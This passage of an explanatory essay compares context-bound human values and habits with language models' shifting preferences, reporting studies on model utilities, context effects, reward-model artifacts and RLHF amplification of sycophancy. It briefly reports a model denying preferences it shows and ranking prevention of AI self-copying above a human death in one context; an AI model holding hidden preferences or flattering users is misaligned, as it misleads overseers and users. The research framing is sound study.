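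It is uncertain whether people systematise their values as much as Ngo's account requires. A commenter on his post asked why anyone who cares about several things would come to care instead about one simpler thing that generates them, since the simpler thing would be at most a useful shortcut. Ngo answered that separate values are often badly defined where they conflict, and that a capable mind has reason to fix this. Another commenter pointed out that a person can also deal with a conflict by adding an exception, as judges seem to do. The rule that a judge must not hear her own son's case settles a conflict between court and family without reducing either to the other.

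Ngo also describes the reverse process, concretization, in which someone who cared about friendship in general comes to care mostly about particular friends. Similarly, a judge might start out caring about fairness everywhere and, after thirty years on the bench, care about it only in court. Her value would then be as narrow as one she had first learned in court.

Shard theory goes further and treats values limited to certain contexts as the normal case. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, who set it out in 2022, describe values as collections of "shards", pieces of decision-making shaped by past reinforcement and activated by particular contexts. A baby who has enjoyed juice develops a juice shard, which at first affects her behavior only when she sees juice. As she learns more about the world, the same shard can influence her plans, so that she goes to the kitchen to look for juice. On this theory,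 an adult's impartiality would also be a shard, active mainly in settings like those where it formed.

If shard theory is right, a preference that does not carry over to a new setting is behaving as values ordinarily do. But habits behave this way too, and shards sound much like habits because they are formed by reinforcement and depend on context. On Pope and Turner's account, shards differ from habits in that they influence plans, which is another form of sensitivity to outcomes. The theory is still speculative. It is meant to cover trained AI systems as well as people, and language models' preferences do vary with the task, but habits alone would also produce that variation. Ngo is broadly sympathetic to the theory but cautions that bargaining among shards could leave some of them with almost no power.

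### What adolescents report

There is better evidence that people's stated values vary between roles. In *Value Differentiation in Adolescence*, Daniel, Schiefer and colleagues (2012) asked pupils in Israel and Germany to rate the same twelve items three times, as a family member, as a student, and as an Israeli or German. One item asked how important it was to them, as a student, to be creative. The items covered four of Schwartz's values: achievement, benevolence, conformity and self-direction. They analysed the answers of 3,497 pupils aged around 11 or 16, some from majority families and others from families who had emigrated from the former Soviet Union.

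The pupils put achievement first as students, but benevolence first as family members and as citizens. The pattern was broadly the same in all four groups. In other work by the same team, each participant answered for only one randomly chosen role, and the results were similar. The differences therefore don't seem to come from asking people the same thing three times. In a master's thesis, *How consistent are Estonian adolescent's values?*, Teras also found that 484 students rated the same values differently as family members, students and Estonians.

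Older pupils' ratings varied more across the three roles, with an average standard deviation per pupil of 0.93 points, compared with 0.83 in the younger group. The difference is small, but it counts against the idea that children start out divided between roles and become more consistent as they mature, at least up to age 16. MacIntyre could reply that the older pupils have had five more years of training in keeping their roles apart.

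A second study, *One and Not the Same* (Daniel, Schiefer and Knafo, 2012), tested whether pupils who rate a value higher than other pupils do in one role also do so in another. Krahe calls this relative consistency, and it can hold even if everyone's priorities change between roles. Among 2,008 pupils from majority families, all the correlations were positive, ranging from 0.21 to 0.60, with an average of 0.42 in Israel and 0.52 in Germany.

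Daniel and colleagues concluded that the rest of the variation shows the influence of context. They compared it with a pilot in which 48 adolescents answered the same questionnaire twice, 24 days apart, and the two sets of answers correlated at 0.49. But that figure lies between the two countries' average correlations between roles, so a good deal of the apparent inconsistency could be noise in the questionnaire. They point out that the pupils rated all the roles in one sitting and could remember their earlier answers, which should have raised the correlations between roles. The objection applies less to the change in priorities in the first study, because random error would not make thousands of pupils give achievement a higher priority in the same role.

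The 2,016 pupils from minority families also rated the values as members of their ethnic group. In Israel these ratings correlated positively with their ratings in other roles. In Germany, among pupils from Turkish and former Soviet families, the ratings for conformity and self-direction correlated negatively with those for the same values in every other role, at between −0.23 and −0.41. Pupils who valued independence more as students tended to value it less as members of their ethnic group. Daniel and colleagues, who had not predicted this, suggest that these adolescents felt that conforming to their ethnic culture was itself an act of independence. If so, a girl who argues with her teachers and obeys her grandmother may be asserting her independence in both places, but a tester would record that she valued it only at school.

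These results are all self-reports by adolescents, and the phrase "as a student" may prompt them to say what students are supposed to care about. The researchers acknowledge that people may regard such values either as part of their true selves or as demands from outside. The first would be a role-bound value and the second would be compliance like J's, but the ratings can't distinguish them.

Another limitation of the wording is that a girl who gives success a low rating "as a family member" has said only that she doesn't much mind whether she is a successful daughter or sister. She may still care about her exams while she is with her family.

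### Where a value is acted on and where it is cared about

A judge may act impartially only in court and still care about impartial courts wherever she is. A tester should therefore check whether she still gives up anything to keep courts impartial when she is off duty, and ignore how she treats her children.

Suppose a property developer offers a judge's family two weeks in his villa. He has no case before any court, and no rule forbids her to accept, but she declines because he may be in court one day. Later, the government proposes to choose which judges hear the cases brought against it. She spends several weekends writing an objection, and she expects to lose a promotion over it. After she retires, she gives money to a group that sends observers to trials. None of this happens in her courtroom, and much of it involves courts she has never sat in. Her concern for impartial courts has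 persisted across these settings, even though she doesn't carry a judge's impartial conduct into all of them.

To show that a judge values fair courts, a sacrifice has to go beyond what her role already requires. Rules forbid many judges to accept gifts, so a judge who refuses one outside work may just be doing her job. A sacrifice she makes after retiring is better evidence. If she makes sacrifices only to protect her own record, and never for other judges' courts, she may value her reputation instead.

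A judge who gives up nothing is harder to interpret. She may have three small children and no free weekends. She may also keep quiet about the government's proposal because a judge who campaigns looks partisan. Her silence would then serve the very value that a tester would take it to show that she lacks. A better test is whether she makes sacrifices that the value could not itself forbid, such as turning down the villa.

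The distinction is easy to apply to the man who checks his kitchen drawer and the man who bites his nails on the bus. The first would leave a meeting to phone home if he remembered that he had left the matches on the kitchen table. The second gives up nothing for short nails at any other time. A defence lawyer is less straightforward. She fights hard for an acquittal, but at home she privately hopes that the jury will convict. A tester who asked about this client would find that she would sacrifice nothing for him off duty. But she takes badly paid cases and donates to a legal aid fund, because she thinks that everyone accused of a crime should have somebody on their side. The tester has to ask about that principle rather than the client, and her conduct in court doesn't show this.

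J would probably pass the test. He might well have spent his Sundays improving timetables and writing to the newspaper about late trains, and if he did, he really valued an orderly railway. But that does not answer MacIntyre's complaint that J refused to find out what the order was for. The judge who gave each family ten minutes might likewise spend every weekend working for impartial courts, and she would still be accountable for the evictions.

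The distinction doesn't settle the case of a player's will to win. A woman plays tennis on Saturdays and chases every ball. By evening she has forgotten the score and would give up nothing to change it, so off the court she shows no sign of caring about winning. Yet during the match she changes tactics when her serve fails and stops at once when her opponent twists an ankle, so she isn't acting from habit. C. Thi Nguyen, in *Games: Agency as Art* (2020), calls aims like hers disposable ends. The player takes on the wish to win during the game because she wants the struggle, and drops it afterwards. Away from the court she still gives things up to play. She pays for court time and looks for opponents who will probably beat her, which would be strange if she valued winning itself.

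The player's will to win is a goal that she reliably adopts every Saturday and then drops. It isn't a value, because a value is a standing concern, and it isn't a habit either. Someone choosing a doubles partner can count on it, but the club shouldn't expect her to give up an evening to help it win the league.

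## Language models whose preferences change with the task

A language model's choices, like the tennis player's will to win, can depend on what it is doing. A model that ranks one country above another when asked directly may reverse the order while drafting a Reddit post. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested a claim that large models have stable values of their own by measuring how often such changes happen.

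### The claim of a single value system

The claim comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of states of the world, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%, and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them, answering only "A" or "B". They then looked for a set of numbers, called utilities, that would reproduce each model's choices. Every outcome x gets an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x), and the chance that the model picks x over y is

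P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Here Φ turns the gap between the two averages into a probability, which is 50% when they are equal and close to 100% when x's average is much higher. No set of averages can fit a model that usually picks x over y, y over z and z over x. Among the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples of options formed such a cycle, and the utilities predicted larger models' choices better. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherent value systems emerge in language models as they get larger.

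They also checked whether the utilities depended on how they asked the questions. With GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, they asked in seven languages, changed the punctuation, added typos, reworded the questions, and replaced the labels "A" and "B" with others such as "Red" and "Blue". Finally, they placed the questions after long records of unrelated programming work. The utilities from all these versions correlated strongly.

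But none of the changes gave the model a different job. Even after the programming records, the choice it faced was unrelated to the code. Similarly, a tester who questioned the judge in court, and then again in court in French, would learn little about how she behaves at home. Coherence doesn't show that preferences persist across settings either, because a model could have a coherent ranking in each of five settings and still have five different rankings.

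### The same choices in five contexts

Trhlik and colleagues asked language models to state their preferences as part of a writing task. They told the model what it was writing in one line before the options, then told it in another line after them to write that piece and say which option it preferred. The pieces were a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a script for a vlog (a video diary). In a fifth, neutral context, the model got only the question. The model could reason for up to 768 tokens, a few hundred words, before choosing. The five models tested were two from the Llama family, Qwen3-30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

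In the first of two studies, the models compared 15 countries on six questions. Four were matters of taste: which country has better vibes, more beautiful people, cooler people or a more interesting culture. The other two, on democracy and life expectancy, can be judged on evidence. Each model judged all 105 pairs of countries on each question, 20 times per context and in both orders, which comes to 126,000 choices. Across both studies, the five models made over 1.2 million choices.

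The researchers presented each pair in both orders to control for bias towards the first option. A model that picks whichever of France and Japan is listed first has shown no preference between them, so the researchers kept a result only if the same country won in both orders. About 80% of trials passed. If the other 20% all came from a model picking by position, then order decided a fifth of the choices. If they came from a model choosing more or less at random, the share without a real preference is nearer two fifths, because half of the random trials would have passed by chance.

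Five models, six questions and ten pairings of the five contexts give 300 comparisons. In 37% of them, the two contexts produced significantly different choices, compared with about 5% expected by chance. Each comparison pools all 105 pairs of countries, so a modest but consistent shift is enough to make it significant, and the 37% is not the share of choices that models reversed. The share of significant comparisons was 40% for the four questions of taste and 31% for the other two. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive model, with 33 of its 60 comparisons significant.

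Trhlik and colleagues reran the study on the larger Llama model with reworded instructions to test whether any change to the prompt would have the same effect. Only 3 of 30 comparisons between the old and new wording were significant, compared with 22 of 60 between contexts for the same model. Rewording moved a country by an average of 0.36 places out of 15, while changing the context moved it by 1.03 places on the questions of taste. Changing the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, made a significant difference in about 5% of comparisons, no more than expected by chance.

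In an earlier audit, Kerche and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini favours the Global North, roughly the world's richer countries, and they treated this as a built-in feature of generative AI. In the new study, all five models moved towards the Global South in vlog scripts and towards the North in the neutral context, relative to their own averages. On questions of taste, the larger Llama model ranked Northern countries 2.68 places higher than Southern ones in the neutral context but only 0.67 places higher in a vlog. An audit that uses only the neutral context therefore tests these models where they favour the North most.

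### How far the exchange rates moved

The second study used 50 outcomes, most of them like those in Mazeika and colleagues' list. They covered human lives, money, animals, the powers of AI systems, the model's own survival and world events. Models ranked these outcomes in broadly the same order whatever they were writing, with curing Alzheimer's disease near the top and nuclear war near the bottom. The average correlation between rankings from two different contexts was 0.96.

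Rankings within a category were less stable. Across the five models, 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts. For human lives, the correlation between the two contexts whose rankings differed most averaged 0.71. Some of these changes may matter little, since the category covers preventing one death, or adding one year of healthy life, in each of seven regions, and outcomes that are nearly tied change places easily. Other changes are harder to dismiss. When writing a school essay, Claude ranked preventing an AI system from copying and modifying itself above preventing a death in six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions when writing a vlog script and for none in the remaining contexts.

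An exchange rate says how much of one thing a model would give up for another. Mazeika and colleagues calculated it by fitting a curve to the utility of different amounts of each good:

U(N) = a ln(N) + b

Suppose, with invented figures, that a is 1 for lives in two countries, and that b is 0 for the first country and 2.3 for the second. One life in the second country then has a utility of 2.3, as do ten lives in the first, since ln(10) is about 2.3. Using this method, the researchers found that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They had not asked the model for this rate, and they note that it may deny having any such preference if asked.

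Trhlik and colleagues used a simpler measure. They set the utility of "no change" to zero, divided one outcome's utility by another's in each of the five contexts, and compared the largest ratio with the smallest. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest ratio was 2.47 times the smallest, averaged across models, ranging from 1.69 for the smaller Llama to 3.68 for Claude. The exchange rate between money and a human life varied by a factor of 1.89.

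The 2.47 is a ratio of utilities, not a number of lives, so it can't be compared with the ten American lives. It also compares the largest of five estimates with the smallest, while the typical difference between two contexts was a factor of 1.55. Some of the spread must be noise. Random errors of 10% in each ratio would alone make the largest of five about 1.26 times the smallest, and errors of about 40% would produce the whole 2.47. Errors that large seem unlikely for most pairs, because each outcome appeared in 980 votes per context. But the researchers tested rewording only on the countries, so nobody knows how much rewording alone would change these rates.

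The size of the shifts also depended on whether the model reasoned aloud before answering, but shifts occurred even when it didn't. When Qwen had to answer immediately, its median shift fell from 2.33 to 1.36 (an appendix gives the first figure as 2.47). In the country study, when the larger Llama had to answer immediately, more of the differences between contexts were significant (41 of 60), but the swing between North and South was smaller.

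### Real conversations and longer answers

Researchers invented all of the choices described so far. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues studied real requests instead. From a sample of 700,000 conversations with Anthropic's Claude models in February 2025, they kept the 308,210 that called for judgement more than fact. A Claude model then labelled the values each reply expressed, finding 3,307 distinct ones.

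A few values, including helpfulness, transparency and thoroughness, appeared in many kinds of task. Most were more specific to certain tasks. "Healthy boundaries" appeared disproportionately when people wanted advice about a relationship, "historical accuracy" when they asked about disputed events, and "human agency" in discussions of technology and ethics. Huang and colleagues connect the steadier values with Schwartz's view that values transcend situations. But even for transparency, which varied least, the standard deviation of its frequency across tasks was 1.23 times the mean.

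The values that Claude expresses only in certain tasks seem similar to the judge's impartiality, and some may be values of that kind. A counsellor should care about a client's boundaries but needn't mention them when the client asks for help with a spreadsheet. But the spreadsheet task also gives Claude no occasion to mention them, just as an extravert has no parties to attend during a pandemic. The tasks weren't randomly assigned either, so people who ask about relationships may differ from those who ask about history, and Claude repeated a value the user had just expressed in about 20% of the conversations where it supported the user's values and in 1.2% of those where it strongly resisted them. The researchers also acknowledge that a Claude model labelling Claude's replies may be biased toward finding helpfulness in them.

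A model's preferences can also change with the form of answer it is asked for, even when the setting stays the same. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (Nair and Wang, 2025) tested five small models, before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, on everyday moral dilemmas such as whether a woman should make her state of health public. Each model first gave a short answer, and the researchers inferred its values from the side it took. It also wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments, with instructions to put those it cared about most first. The values that came first in the long answers correlated only weakly with those inferred from the short ones. They also differed between long answers of different lengths, though answers with 10 and 20 arguments were closer to each other than to those with 5. The assistant training improved consistency only modestly.

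Part of that disagreement could come from the measures, since taking a side is different from ordering a list of arguments, and GPT-4o had to decide which values each argument expressed. Most of the models gave significantly consistent results when they wrote another long answer of the same length, so pure randomness is an unlikely explanation, at least for the long answers. It is also hard to see why playing a role would require valuing privacy more in ten arguments than in five.

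### Three readings of a shift

Suppose a model ranks Kenya above Switzerland in a vlog script but below it when asked directly. Under the persistence test, both preferences would count as habits. At least three explanations are possible, and they lead to different predictions.

The shift may be a role-bound value, like the judge's. If so, it should follow from the role's purpose, survive a change of style, and not affect questions on which the role has no bearing. The results give this account little support. The news article has the clearest duty of impartiality of any context in the study, yet the larger Llama favoured the North there by 2.61 places, almost exactly as much as in the neutral context. A newspaper's duties have no bearing on which country has the longer life expectancy. When Claude wrote as a Reddit poster, it became more favourable to owing money and to a crash in the American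 housing market. Some Reddit posters do write as if debt were welcome, but they have no duty that would make it so.

That example suits the second account, on which the model imitates how people write in the genre. It learned from human text, and the words "Reddit post" make it more likely to produce what such posts contain, including opinions. This would be a habit in the strict sense, with the name of the genre as its cue. The account predicts that choices will shift along with style, that the shift will match what people write in that genre, and that models trained on similar text will shift in similar directions. Vlog scripts and Reddit posts had five to ten times as many contractions as neutral answers, so style did change. The five models, from developers in three countries, also shifted the same way between North and South. Trhlik and colleagues infer that the shifts come from the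 models' original training on text rather than their later training as assistants. That is plausible, but they didn't test it, since neither study of choices included models without the later training. They also didn't compare the choices with real vlogs or posts. They leave open whether a model is guessing what the user expects, in which case its choices should shift when the audience changes and the genre stays the same.

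The model may instead have no stable preference and produce an answer only because it was asked for one. Its answers should then vary as much with wording and option order as with context. This account is wrong for the broad ranking of outcomes, and the rewording results count against it for most of the country rankings too. It fits better for near-ties and for the trials that failed the order control. According to Trhlik and colleagues' appendix, Claude chose the same country in both orders in 92% of neutral trials but only 72% of Reddit trials, and all five models were most consistent in the neutral context. So a new context sometimes weakens a preference without replacing it. The researchers' main comparisons leave out the inconsistent trials, which makes the models look more decided than they are.

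Imitation seems the best explanation of the regular shifts, but these experiments can't establish it because each context changed the job, the style and the audience together. An experimenter could separate job from style by asking for a news report in a vlog's chatty style and a travel vlog in newspaper prose. A role-bound value becomes more likely if the choices follow the job, and imitation becomes more likely if they follow the style. If they follow neither, and rewording the prompt changes them just as much, the model probably had no preference.

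An even better case would be a genre in which people often do the job badly. Headlines about medical research, for example, are meant to inform readers, but many overstate the findings. A model that imitates headlines will overstate them too, whereas one with a role-bound concern for accuracy will write a duller, accurate headline even when all the examples in its prompt are exaggerated. Similarly, people who prepare accounts sometimes make the numbers look better to meet a target, so the developer who worried about falsified figures could fill the prompt with such accounts and check whether the model still reports accurate figures.

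## Habits and biases that people carry into every setting

A preference that shifts with the task, as the language models' preferences did, fails the persistence test whether or not it expresses a value. Other preferences pass the test without expressing a value, because they come from a habit or bias that hardly depends on the setting. People can develop a pervasive habit, one that appears in nearly every setting, in at least three ways.

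### Why some habits appear everywhere

The simplest reason a habit appears in every setting is that the person carries its cue around, as with the wristwatch. A man who strokes his beard when he is bored will do it at lectures, on trains and at funerals, because he can get bored at any of them. The format of a choice can also be a cue. Someone who always picks the middle of three sizes will do so with coffee, paint and moving vans, as long as each is offered in three sizes.

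The cue can also be an inner state, which may be why habits of thought are hard to escape. In *Mental Habits* (2007), the psychologist Bas Verplanken and his colleagues separated what people think about themselves from how habitually they think it. Two women may both think they are bad at their jobs, but one thinks so after a poor appraisal and wonders whether it is true, while the other thinks so when she drops a cup, when a friend gets promoted and when she wakes at four in the morning. Verplanken's questionnaire asked people whether negative thoughts about themselves came often, started unintentionally and were hard to control. High scorers tended to have lower self-esteem, and nine months later they reported more anxiety and depression, even after the researchers controlled for how negative the thoughts were. But people may not notice such thoughts starting, so their reports are only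 a rough measure of habit.

A tester who heard the woman with the cup criticise herself at work, at home and on holiday might conclude that she holds herself to high standards, but she might also do it out of habit. If she has high standards, a job done well should satisfy her, at least briefly, and she should be hardest on herself about things that matter. If she is as harsh about the cup as about her work, and praise makes no difference, habit is the better explanation.

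A habit can also become pervasive because someone learned it in many places. Most of the rats had learned to press a lever in only one box, but suppose a girl's parents, grandmother and school staff all praise her for clearing her plate. The tables, the food and the adults differ, so the habit doesn't come to depend on any of them, and almost any new meal resembles one of the old ones. Thirty years later she finishes a dry sandwich on a plane. She throws out the leftovers in her fridge without a thought, so she probably isn't finishing the sandwich because she dislikes waste, though it may look that way.

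Some biases come from how people make choices in general, not from practice. A well-known one is the tendency to stick with the default, the option that takes effect if a person does nothing. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked people online to imagine that they had just moved to a new state and had to decide whether to be organ donors. When the default was not to donate, 42% chose to become donors, while 82% stayed donors when the default was to donate, and 79% chose to donate when there was no default.

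People tend to keep a default because doing nothing takes less effort, the default can look like a recommendation, and switching may feel like giving something up. These reasons aren't specific to organ donation, so the same tendency can appear with pensions, insurance and phone privacy settings. Keeping the default can serve a person's aims, as when a new employee trusts his company to have picked a decent pension and would rather spend the evening with his children. The tendency is a bias if it persists when he has no reason to trust the default and a good deal to lose.

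Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues (2012), in *How General Are Risk Preferences?*, found signs of something similar in employees' real insurance choices at Alcoa, an American aluminium company. Alcoa replaced its health insurance options for 2004, so nobody could keep an old one. The correlation between employees' levels of cover in 2003 and 2004 was only 0.198. Between 2004 and 2005, when the options were not redesigned, it was between 0.85 and 0.9, which the researchers attributed to inertia. Part of the difference must come from the redesign itself, since the new menu had five options instead of three. Still, a tester who saw only the 2004 and 2005 choices could easily have mistaken inertia for firm preferences.

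### Shoppers who moved to another state

Moving house is a natural change of domain, and it lasts much longer than a laboratory experiment. In *The Evolution of Brand Preferences*, Bronnenberg, Dubé and Gentzkow (2012) combined records of what American households bought with records of where the shoppers had lived. Brands of packaged goods such as coffee sell better in some states than in others, so the researchers could compare migrants' purchases with those of residents of their old and new states.

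On average, about 60% of the gap closed at once. The rest closed so slowly that it took more than twenty years to halve. In an invented example, 70% of coffee buyers in the old state and 40% in the new one choose brand A over brand B. Soon after the move, about 52% of migrants' purchases would be brand A, and twenty years later the figure would still be above 46%.

When shoppers move to a new region, the prices, shelves and advertising they see change at once, which can explain the immediate shift in what they buy. Lasting preferences from past experience explain why the shift is incomplete. Bronnenberg, Dubé and Gentzkow estimate that these preferences account for 40% of the geographic variation in brands' market shares.

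The persistence test does not clearly classify a preference that is 60% gone. That figure is an average, so it could mean that each migrant changed most of their purchases, or that most migrants changed all of theirs and the rest changed none.

The remaining preference looks more like a habit than a value. Competing brands are often nearly the same product, and few people regard a brand of coffee as an ideal. Moving house also leaves many of the cues in place, because the shopper still runs out of coffee and still looks for the red lid. One would expect a slow fade if each purchase of the new brand weakened the old association a little.

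A shopper could reply that she buys the old brand because she trusts it, and that this is a sensible way to avoid bad coffee. She would then value good coffee, and should switch once she learns that another brand is as good and cheaper. But she has had twenty years to find out, which makes her explanation less plausible.

### Migrants who kept the food of home

Atkin (2016), in *The Caloric Costs of Culture*, studied migrants who had more to lose. He used two Indian government surveys, from 1983 and 1987–88, that recorded household purchases of 169 foods and where people had moved from. Atkin (2013), a working paper with the same title, describes the design in detail. The data cover 245,334 households. About 60% of the urban households and 66% of the rural ones got fewer calories than the official norm. The surveys took ten households from each village or city block, so Atkin could compare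 migrants from other states with neighbours who faced nearly the same prices.

Indian states differ greatly in what people eat, and prices alone don't explain it. The price of rice relative to wheat was about the same in Kerala as in Punjab, and the two grains provided similar calories per rupee. Yet Keralans ate thirteen times as much rice as wheat, while Punjabis ate ten times as much wheat as rice.

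Migrants took these tastes with them. They got 1.6% fewer calories on average than similar neighbours who spent the same on food. The loss was greatest when both husband and wife had migrated to a village where the usual diet of their home state was poor value. According to MIT News' *Counting calories*, the loss in the published paper was 7.2% for these households and 5.3% for the impoverished ones among them. Atkin found no loss where the home diet cost no more per calorie than the local one.

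Atkin found no evidence that the loss shrank with time, with education, or when somebody in the household came from the area. It should have shrunk in all three cases if the cause was that migrants didn't know the local foods, or lacked the pots and recipes to cook them well. The loss was also larger in households where only the husband had migrated than in those where only the wife had. If unfamiliarity with local ingredients were the cause, the reverse should have been true, because women usually bought and cooked the food.

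This last result also counts against explaining the preference as a habit of shopping or cooking. The person whose taste prevailed was often not the one who cooked, so he presumably had to ask for what he wanted. In a new state, with a wife who grew up on other food, he may have to persuade her to make rice, which is a different act from eating what he is served.

The economist Nancy Qian told MIT News that the study shows the importance of "cultural norms, or habits". But economists use "habit" differently from psychologists. In economics, habit formation usually means that consuming something now makes a person want it more later, and Atkin uses this idea to explain why regions came to prefer the grains that grow well there. A man who grew up on rice may want rice when he asks for it, and would presumably refuse it if it had spoiled. If so, he isn't acting from habit in the narrow sense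 psychologists use, even if eating rice gave him the taste for it.

There is some evidence for habit. Hunger, mealtimes and the family pot move with the household, and people learn to expect rice over thousands of meals in many different rooms. Giving something up for a preference also doesn't prove that a person is weighing what they get in return, as the cinema-goers who ate stale popcorn showed. The most troubling example is the Bengal famine of 1943, which killed at least 1.5 million people. The official inquiry reported that efforts to persuade people to eat wheat at home instead of rice had little success, and that wheat was deteriorating in the stores. A preference that persists even during starvation hardly looks like one concern weighed against others. But people in Bengal in 1943 may not have known how to prepare wheat, and Atkin's tests for ignorance and missing recipes don't settle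 this because they used data from the 1980s.

But food can also be part of a religion or a way of staying close to a family. A Hindu who refuses beef can give reasons, and would refuse it even at a feast where it was free. A mother who cooks the dishes of her home state so that her children will know where they come from probably also teaches them its songs. The smaller loss among impoverished households may mean that people give up some of what they like when they can least afford it, though the difference between 7.2% and 5.3% is too small to prove much.

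The food tastes therefore seem closer to values than the brand tastes do. They survived in households that gave up something important for them, and people seem to have actively demanded these foods. But purchase records can't show how much of a household's wish for rice was a concern it would defend and how much was only what everyone expected for dinner. Knowing how much each family changed its diet when rice became more expensive would help.

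### A consistent attitude to risk

Even someone who is equally cautious about everything might not value caution. Einav and colleagues could test for such consistency at Alcoa, where they saw six decisions about money by each of 12,752 employees. Five were choices of insurance for health, prescription drugs, dental care, short-term disability and long-term disability. The sixth was how much of their contributions to a 401(k), an American workplace retirement account, to put into the safest funds. Within each domain, the options differed essentially in how much financial risk the employee kept.

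The researchers mainly measured relative consistency, meaning whether employees who were more cautious than their colleagues in one decision were also more cautious in others. The average rank correlation across the fifteen pairs of decisions was 0.19. It was 0.59 between the two kinds of disability insurance and 0.40 between health and drug insurance, but no more than about 0.06 between the retirement account and any kind of insurance. Controlling for predicted and actual claims lowered the correlations only slightly, which suggests they do not mainly reflect people who expect to be ill buying more of every kind of cover.

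Perfectly consistent people can produce a correlation even lower than the average of 0.19. In a group of a hundred employees, each with a fixed level of caution, one policy might be so cheap that all but the boldest employee buy it, and another so expensive that only the most cautious employee does. The correlation between the two choices would then be about 0.01. Einav and colleagues therefore compared how well an employee's other choices and personal details predicted each choice. The other choices predicted a given insurance choice at least four times as well as age, sex, pay and other personal details did. For the retirement account, the personal details predicted about ten times as well as the insurance choices did.

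They also estimated how many employees could have made all six choices with one level of caution. Suppose that caution runs from 0 to 10, that a woman's health plan fits any level above 4, and that her drug plan fits levels from 3 to 6. Anything between 4 and 6 explains both. If her retirement account fits only levels below 2, no single level explains all three. To find the levels that fit, the researchers assumed that people choose the option with the highest average value of

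u(w − λc − p)

Here w is the employee's wealth, c the costs the insurance leaves her to pay, and p the premium. The function u describes how much she values a given amount of money, and its shape reflects her caution. Each domain has its own factor λ, the same for everyone, which adjusts for how people see the risk there. If λ is 0.5, employees decide as if a $1,000 bill would be $500.

When the researchers chose these factors to make as many employees consistent as possible, about 30% were consistent across all six decisions. With every factor set to 1, the share fell to about 5% (8% in their results table). Letting only the retirement account's factor vary raised the share to 28%, so much of the inconsistency is between insurance and investment decisions.

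Amy Finkelstein, one of the researchers, told MIT News' *Study* that one could legitimately read the 30% either as support for general risk preferences or as evidence that many risk preferences depend on context. The economist Daniel Silverman added that a person with a single attitude to risk might still make very different choices across domains to balance the particular risks. The 30% therefore doesn't reliably measure the share of people with a stable attitude to risk.

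Employees can also count as consistent without having a stable risk preference. Across the five insurance decisions, 38% of employees were consistent, but 26% had taken the safest option every time, a pattern that always fits the model. Alcoa put all five decisions on the same worksheet, and its brochures numbered the options from the least cover to the most, so an employee who always ticked the last option would look extremely cautious. The consistency nearly disappeared in the retirement account, which had a different format.

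This can't be the whole explanation, because a habit of ticking the last option should link all the insurance choices about equally, and choices about similar kinds of cover were much more strongly correlated. Defaults don't explain the consistency either. The default drug plan was the safest and the default health plan the second safest, so an employee who ignored the forms would have looked careful about both. But the average correlation rose slightly when the researchers left out the roughly one in ten employees whose insurance choices all matched the defaults.

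Suppose some employees really are cautious in every setting. One may value security, which Schwartz counts among the basic values. She keeps savings for emergencies, tests her smoke alarm and takes the safer of two jobs, all for the sake of security. Another may have a cautious temperament, a trait in Allport's sense, that he would rather be without and might pay a therapist to reduce. A third may have no separate concern for caution. In the economists' model, she can be cautious just because losing $1,000 would hurt her more than gaining $1,000 would help, since the money she would lose pays for things she needs more. A fourth may overestimate the chance of disaster everywhere, which is a bias.

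The Alcoa results fit a modest trait better than a general value. Someone who valued financial security above most things should have cared about it in a retirement account to which employees contributed an average of $4,616 a year. This evidence is not decisive, because employees may have had safe savings elsewhere or thought that shares were safe enough over thirty years.

The prices show that a single cautious choice reveals little. The safest drug plan cost employees an average of $181 a year more than the riskiest and would have paid an average employee about $249 more, so even somebody indifferent to risk had reason to take it. The safest long-term disability plan cost $152 more and would have paid about $17 more, although the $17 figure is probably too low because the claims data stop after about two years. An employee who picked the safest plan in both cases may have chosen the drug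 plan because it was a good deal and the disability plan out of fear. If that fear was mistaken, learning the odds of a long disability should reduce it, and she might drop the extra cover. But if she values security, she might reasonably keep the cover, because she could lose her house during a long disability.

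## Reward-model artifacts that spread through a language model's output

Language models can pick up pervasive habits much as the girl learned to clear her plate, through approval in many different settings. Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a second model trained on people's preference judgements to score answers to all kinds of requests. If it scores answers slightly higher for containing a certain phrase, that phrase may become more common in recipes, legal advice and computer code alike. The phrase is then a reward-model artifact, a trait that exists because the reward happened to favour it, not because anyone wanted it.

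### From a slight preference to a habit

The process starts with people comparing pairs of answers to the same request. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined 2,500 such comparisons from a collection used to train many leading reward models. When one answer contained a list and the other didn't, raters chose the one with the list 65.5% of the time. The lists may have been easier to read, or the answers with lists may also have been better in other ways.

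The reward model then learns to give each answer a score, so that the gap between two scores predicts which answer a rater would choose. In the most common version, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

where r is the score. A reward model with nothing else to go on would match the 65.5% by scoring answers with lists 0.64 higher, since ln(0.655/0.345) is about 0.64.

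Next, the developer uses reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from how the model wrote before. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what this training would produce if it worked perfectly. It would multiply the old probability of each answer by e^(βr) and then rescale the results so that they add up to one. The number β measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores. If a feature adds a fixed amount Δ to an answer's score, then

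odds of the feature after training = odds before × e^(βΔ)

Suppose a model uses lists in 20% of its answers, and a list adds 0.64 to the score. The share rises to 32% when β is 1, but it reaches 86% when β is 5, even though raters preferred lists only about two times in three. This can happen without any rater wanting lists in 86% of answers, because raters compare one pair at a time and never see how often the finished model will use lists.

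Training of this kind can amplify a tendency but can't create one. If the model never used lists, the odds of it using one would stay at zero. Shapira and colleagues prove more generally that a feature becomes more common exactly when answers containing it are overrepresented among those with high rewards, using a measure that gives the highest rewards extra weight.

The last step is to reuse the model's answers as training data, for the same model or a later one. A model trained on those answers starts with the feature already more common. If the feature starts at 32%, another gentle round of training with β at 1 raises it to 47%.

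### What reward models favour

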